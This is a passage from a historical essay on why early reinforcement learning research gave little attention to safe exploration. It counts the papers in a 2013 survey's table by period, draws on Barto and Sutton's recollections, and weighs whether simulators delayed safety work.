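Gu, Yang and colleagues wrote in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that safe control has a long history but that research on safe RL algorithms was still in its early stages. Control engineers also tested safe learning on hardware. Kushwaha and colleagues cite a 2012 demonstration in which Gillula and Tomlin had a quadrotor learn in flight with a guarantee that it would stay within altitude limits. García and Fernández's comparison table does not include this work.

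Barto thinks early AI and control engineering had too little contact. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel and Richard Bellman, the developer of dynamic programming, used closely related ideas, yet Barto has found no publication in which either cites the other. But by 1991 Barto and Sutton were citing the control literature. Schneider took his caution from dual control, and Perkins and Barto took their Lyapunov functions from control engineering. The separation of the fields therefore only partly explains why RL researchers took so long to borrow control methods. Many of those methods also required equations describing the machine, which the typical RL learner did not have.

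The early work is harder to find because "safe RL" has several meanings. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call the term heavily overloaded and distinguish four: performing consistently, keeping within constraints, pursuing the true objective, and letting people intervene. A learner that meets the last two could still destroy itself early in training.

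The name can also make the early literature look larger than it was, because a later survey can list researchers who only wanted a faster learner as pioneers of safety.

### Counting the papers

The comparison table in García and Fernández's survey lists 37 different works. Counting each work by its own date, and separating those that change the objective from those that change exploration, gives the following:

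| Period | Number of works in each year | Objective | Exploration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1990 | 1972: 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1990–1999 | 1992: 1; 1994: 2; 1997: 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2000–2009 | 2001: 1; 2002: 4; 2003: 1; 2004: 3; 2005: 3; 2006: 2; 2008: 2; 2009: 1 | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| 2010–2013 | 2010: 4; 2011: 1; 2012: 5; 2013: 5 | 7 | 8 | 15 |

The rate rises from 0.4 works a year in the 1990s to 1.7 in the 2000s and 3.75 after that. The 1972 entry, by Howard and Matheson, predates the modern field. The table lists no works between 1973 and 1991, which fits a delay of about ten years after the pole balancer.

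These numbers are so small that a few omissions matter. Adding the work of Schneider, of Singh and colleagues, and of Coraluppi and Marcus, along with Neuneier and Mihatsch's 1998 paper, would double the total for the 1990s. The table also leaves out Hans and colleagues' 2008 paper, although the survey's introduction cites it.

García and Fernández submitted their survey in December 2013, just as deep RL was beginning. Brunke and colleagues reported that publications had grown more than tenfold by 2021, to over a thousand. Physics simulators were important to RL's progress over the same years. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most RL applications were still "merely simulations that do not take safety into account".

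The growth of safety research before training moved to real machines is the strongest evidence against the claim that simulation caused the neglect. If harmless failures were enough to keep researchers away from safety, the subject should have stayed small until that move. One possible reply is that researchers had begun to expect the move, as Ray and colleagues did in 2019. Simulators would then encourage neglect only while nobody expects to leave them soon. This version is more plausible, but it makes the expected use of a learner the main cause and the simulator a secondary one.

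Simulators also made safety easier to study. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented simulated tasks for eight safety problems, including safe exploration. Each task has a performance function, hidden from the learner, that measures whether the learner behaves as its designers intended.

The counts are also limited because they omit the total number of RL papers. If that total grew tenfold too, safety research only kept its share. The counts are therefore compatible with safety research having been rare because RL research was rare.

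### The founders' testimony

Barto and Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025, recall in Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025) that their approach was unfashionable for much of their careers. Barto's 2019 article also describes RL as marginal within AI until recently.

According to the article, Barto joined a project in the late 1970s to assess the physiologist Harry Klopf's hypothesis that individual neurons seek something like pleasure and avoid something like pain. The group found that AI researchers had mostly neglected learning by trial and error, partly because they confused it with learning from errors that a teacher corrects by supplying the right answer. The founders first had to show that trial and error was a separate kind of learning and worth studying, and they could do both without considering what the errors might damage.

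Robert Crites and Barto's elevator controller came close to practical use. Barto writes that they never worked with an elevator company because Crites took an unrelated job right after his doctorate. The project therefore stayed in the simulator for a reason unrelated to danger.

In the 2018 edition of their textbook, Sutton and Barto ask how a learner can get enough experience without harming its environment, other agents or itself, or at least while keeping the probability of harm acceptably low. They call making RL acceptably safe in physical environments one of the most pressing areas for future research, and say that control engineers had faced similar problems from the beginning. They write that in most applications policies came from simulated experience, but they do not say that simulators caused researchers to neglect safety.

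Barto told Brodsky in the interview *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future* that real-world learning is difficult because physical experience is much slower than simulation and because a robot's error can damage the machine.

The founders' best-known recent remarks on safety criticise how companies release finished products. TechSpot reported Barto's view that companies should not release AI software to millions of people without safeguards, which he and Sutton compared to testing a bridge by opening it to the public. This is not an admission that their own field had neglected safe exploration. Sutton is also less worried about AI than such remarks might suggest. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes a speech in which he said that certain organisations and people stoke the fear of AI and benefit from it.

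### What led researchers to use simulators

Simulation could have delayed safety research by removing the pressure to do it. A researcher who never has to repair anything can work for years without asking how to prevent breakages. But some of the reasons researchers chose simulators could also have delayed safety research directly.

The 2018 textbook lists four advantages of simulated experience. It avoids undesirable consequences in the real world, supplies almost unlimited data, generally costs less and often runs faster. The claim that researchers neglected safety does not fit those who chose simulation to avoid danger, as Grefenstette's group did. It fits those who chose it for speed or data much better, because simulation kept their experiments safe without their having to think about it.

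Barto's article adds another reason for simulation, which is that it made some large problems practical to compute. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ positions, and by a rough calculation at the time, conventional dynamic programming would have needed over 1,000 years to go through them once. TD-Gammon needed about a million games, because it worked only on positions that came up in play. The elevator simulator similarly could produce typical outcomes without anyone specifying their probabilities. Both projects used RL as a method of calculation, with no physical learner that could be harmed, so the researchers would have wanted simulated trials even if real ones had been perfectly safe.

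Without simulators, researchers would probably have done much less RL in the 1980s, and most of what remained would have been on machines that were cheap to crash. Anderson's network and the elevator controller needed so many trials that training them on hardware would have been impractical. Pole balancers could run on hardware, as those of Jervis and Fallside and the Liverpool team did, but neither rig led to research on safe exploration.
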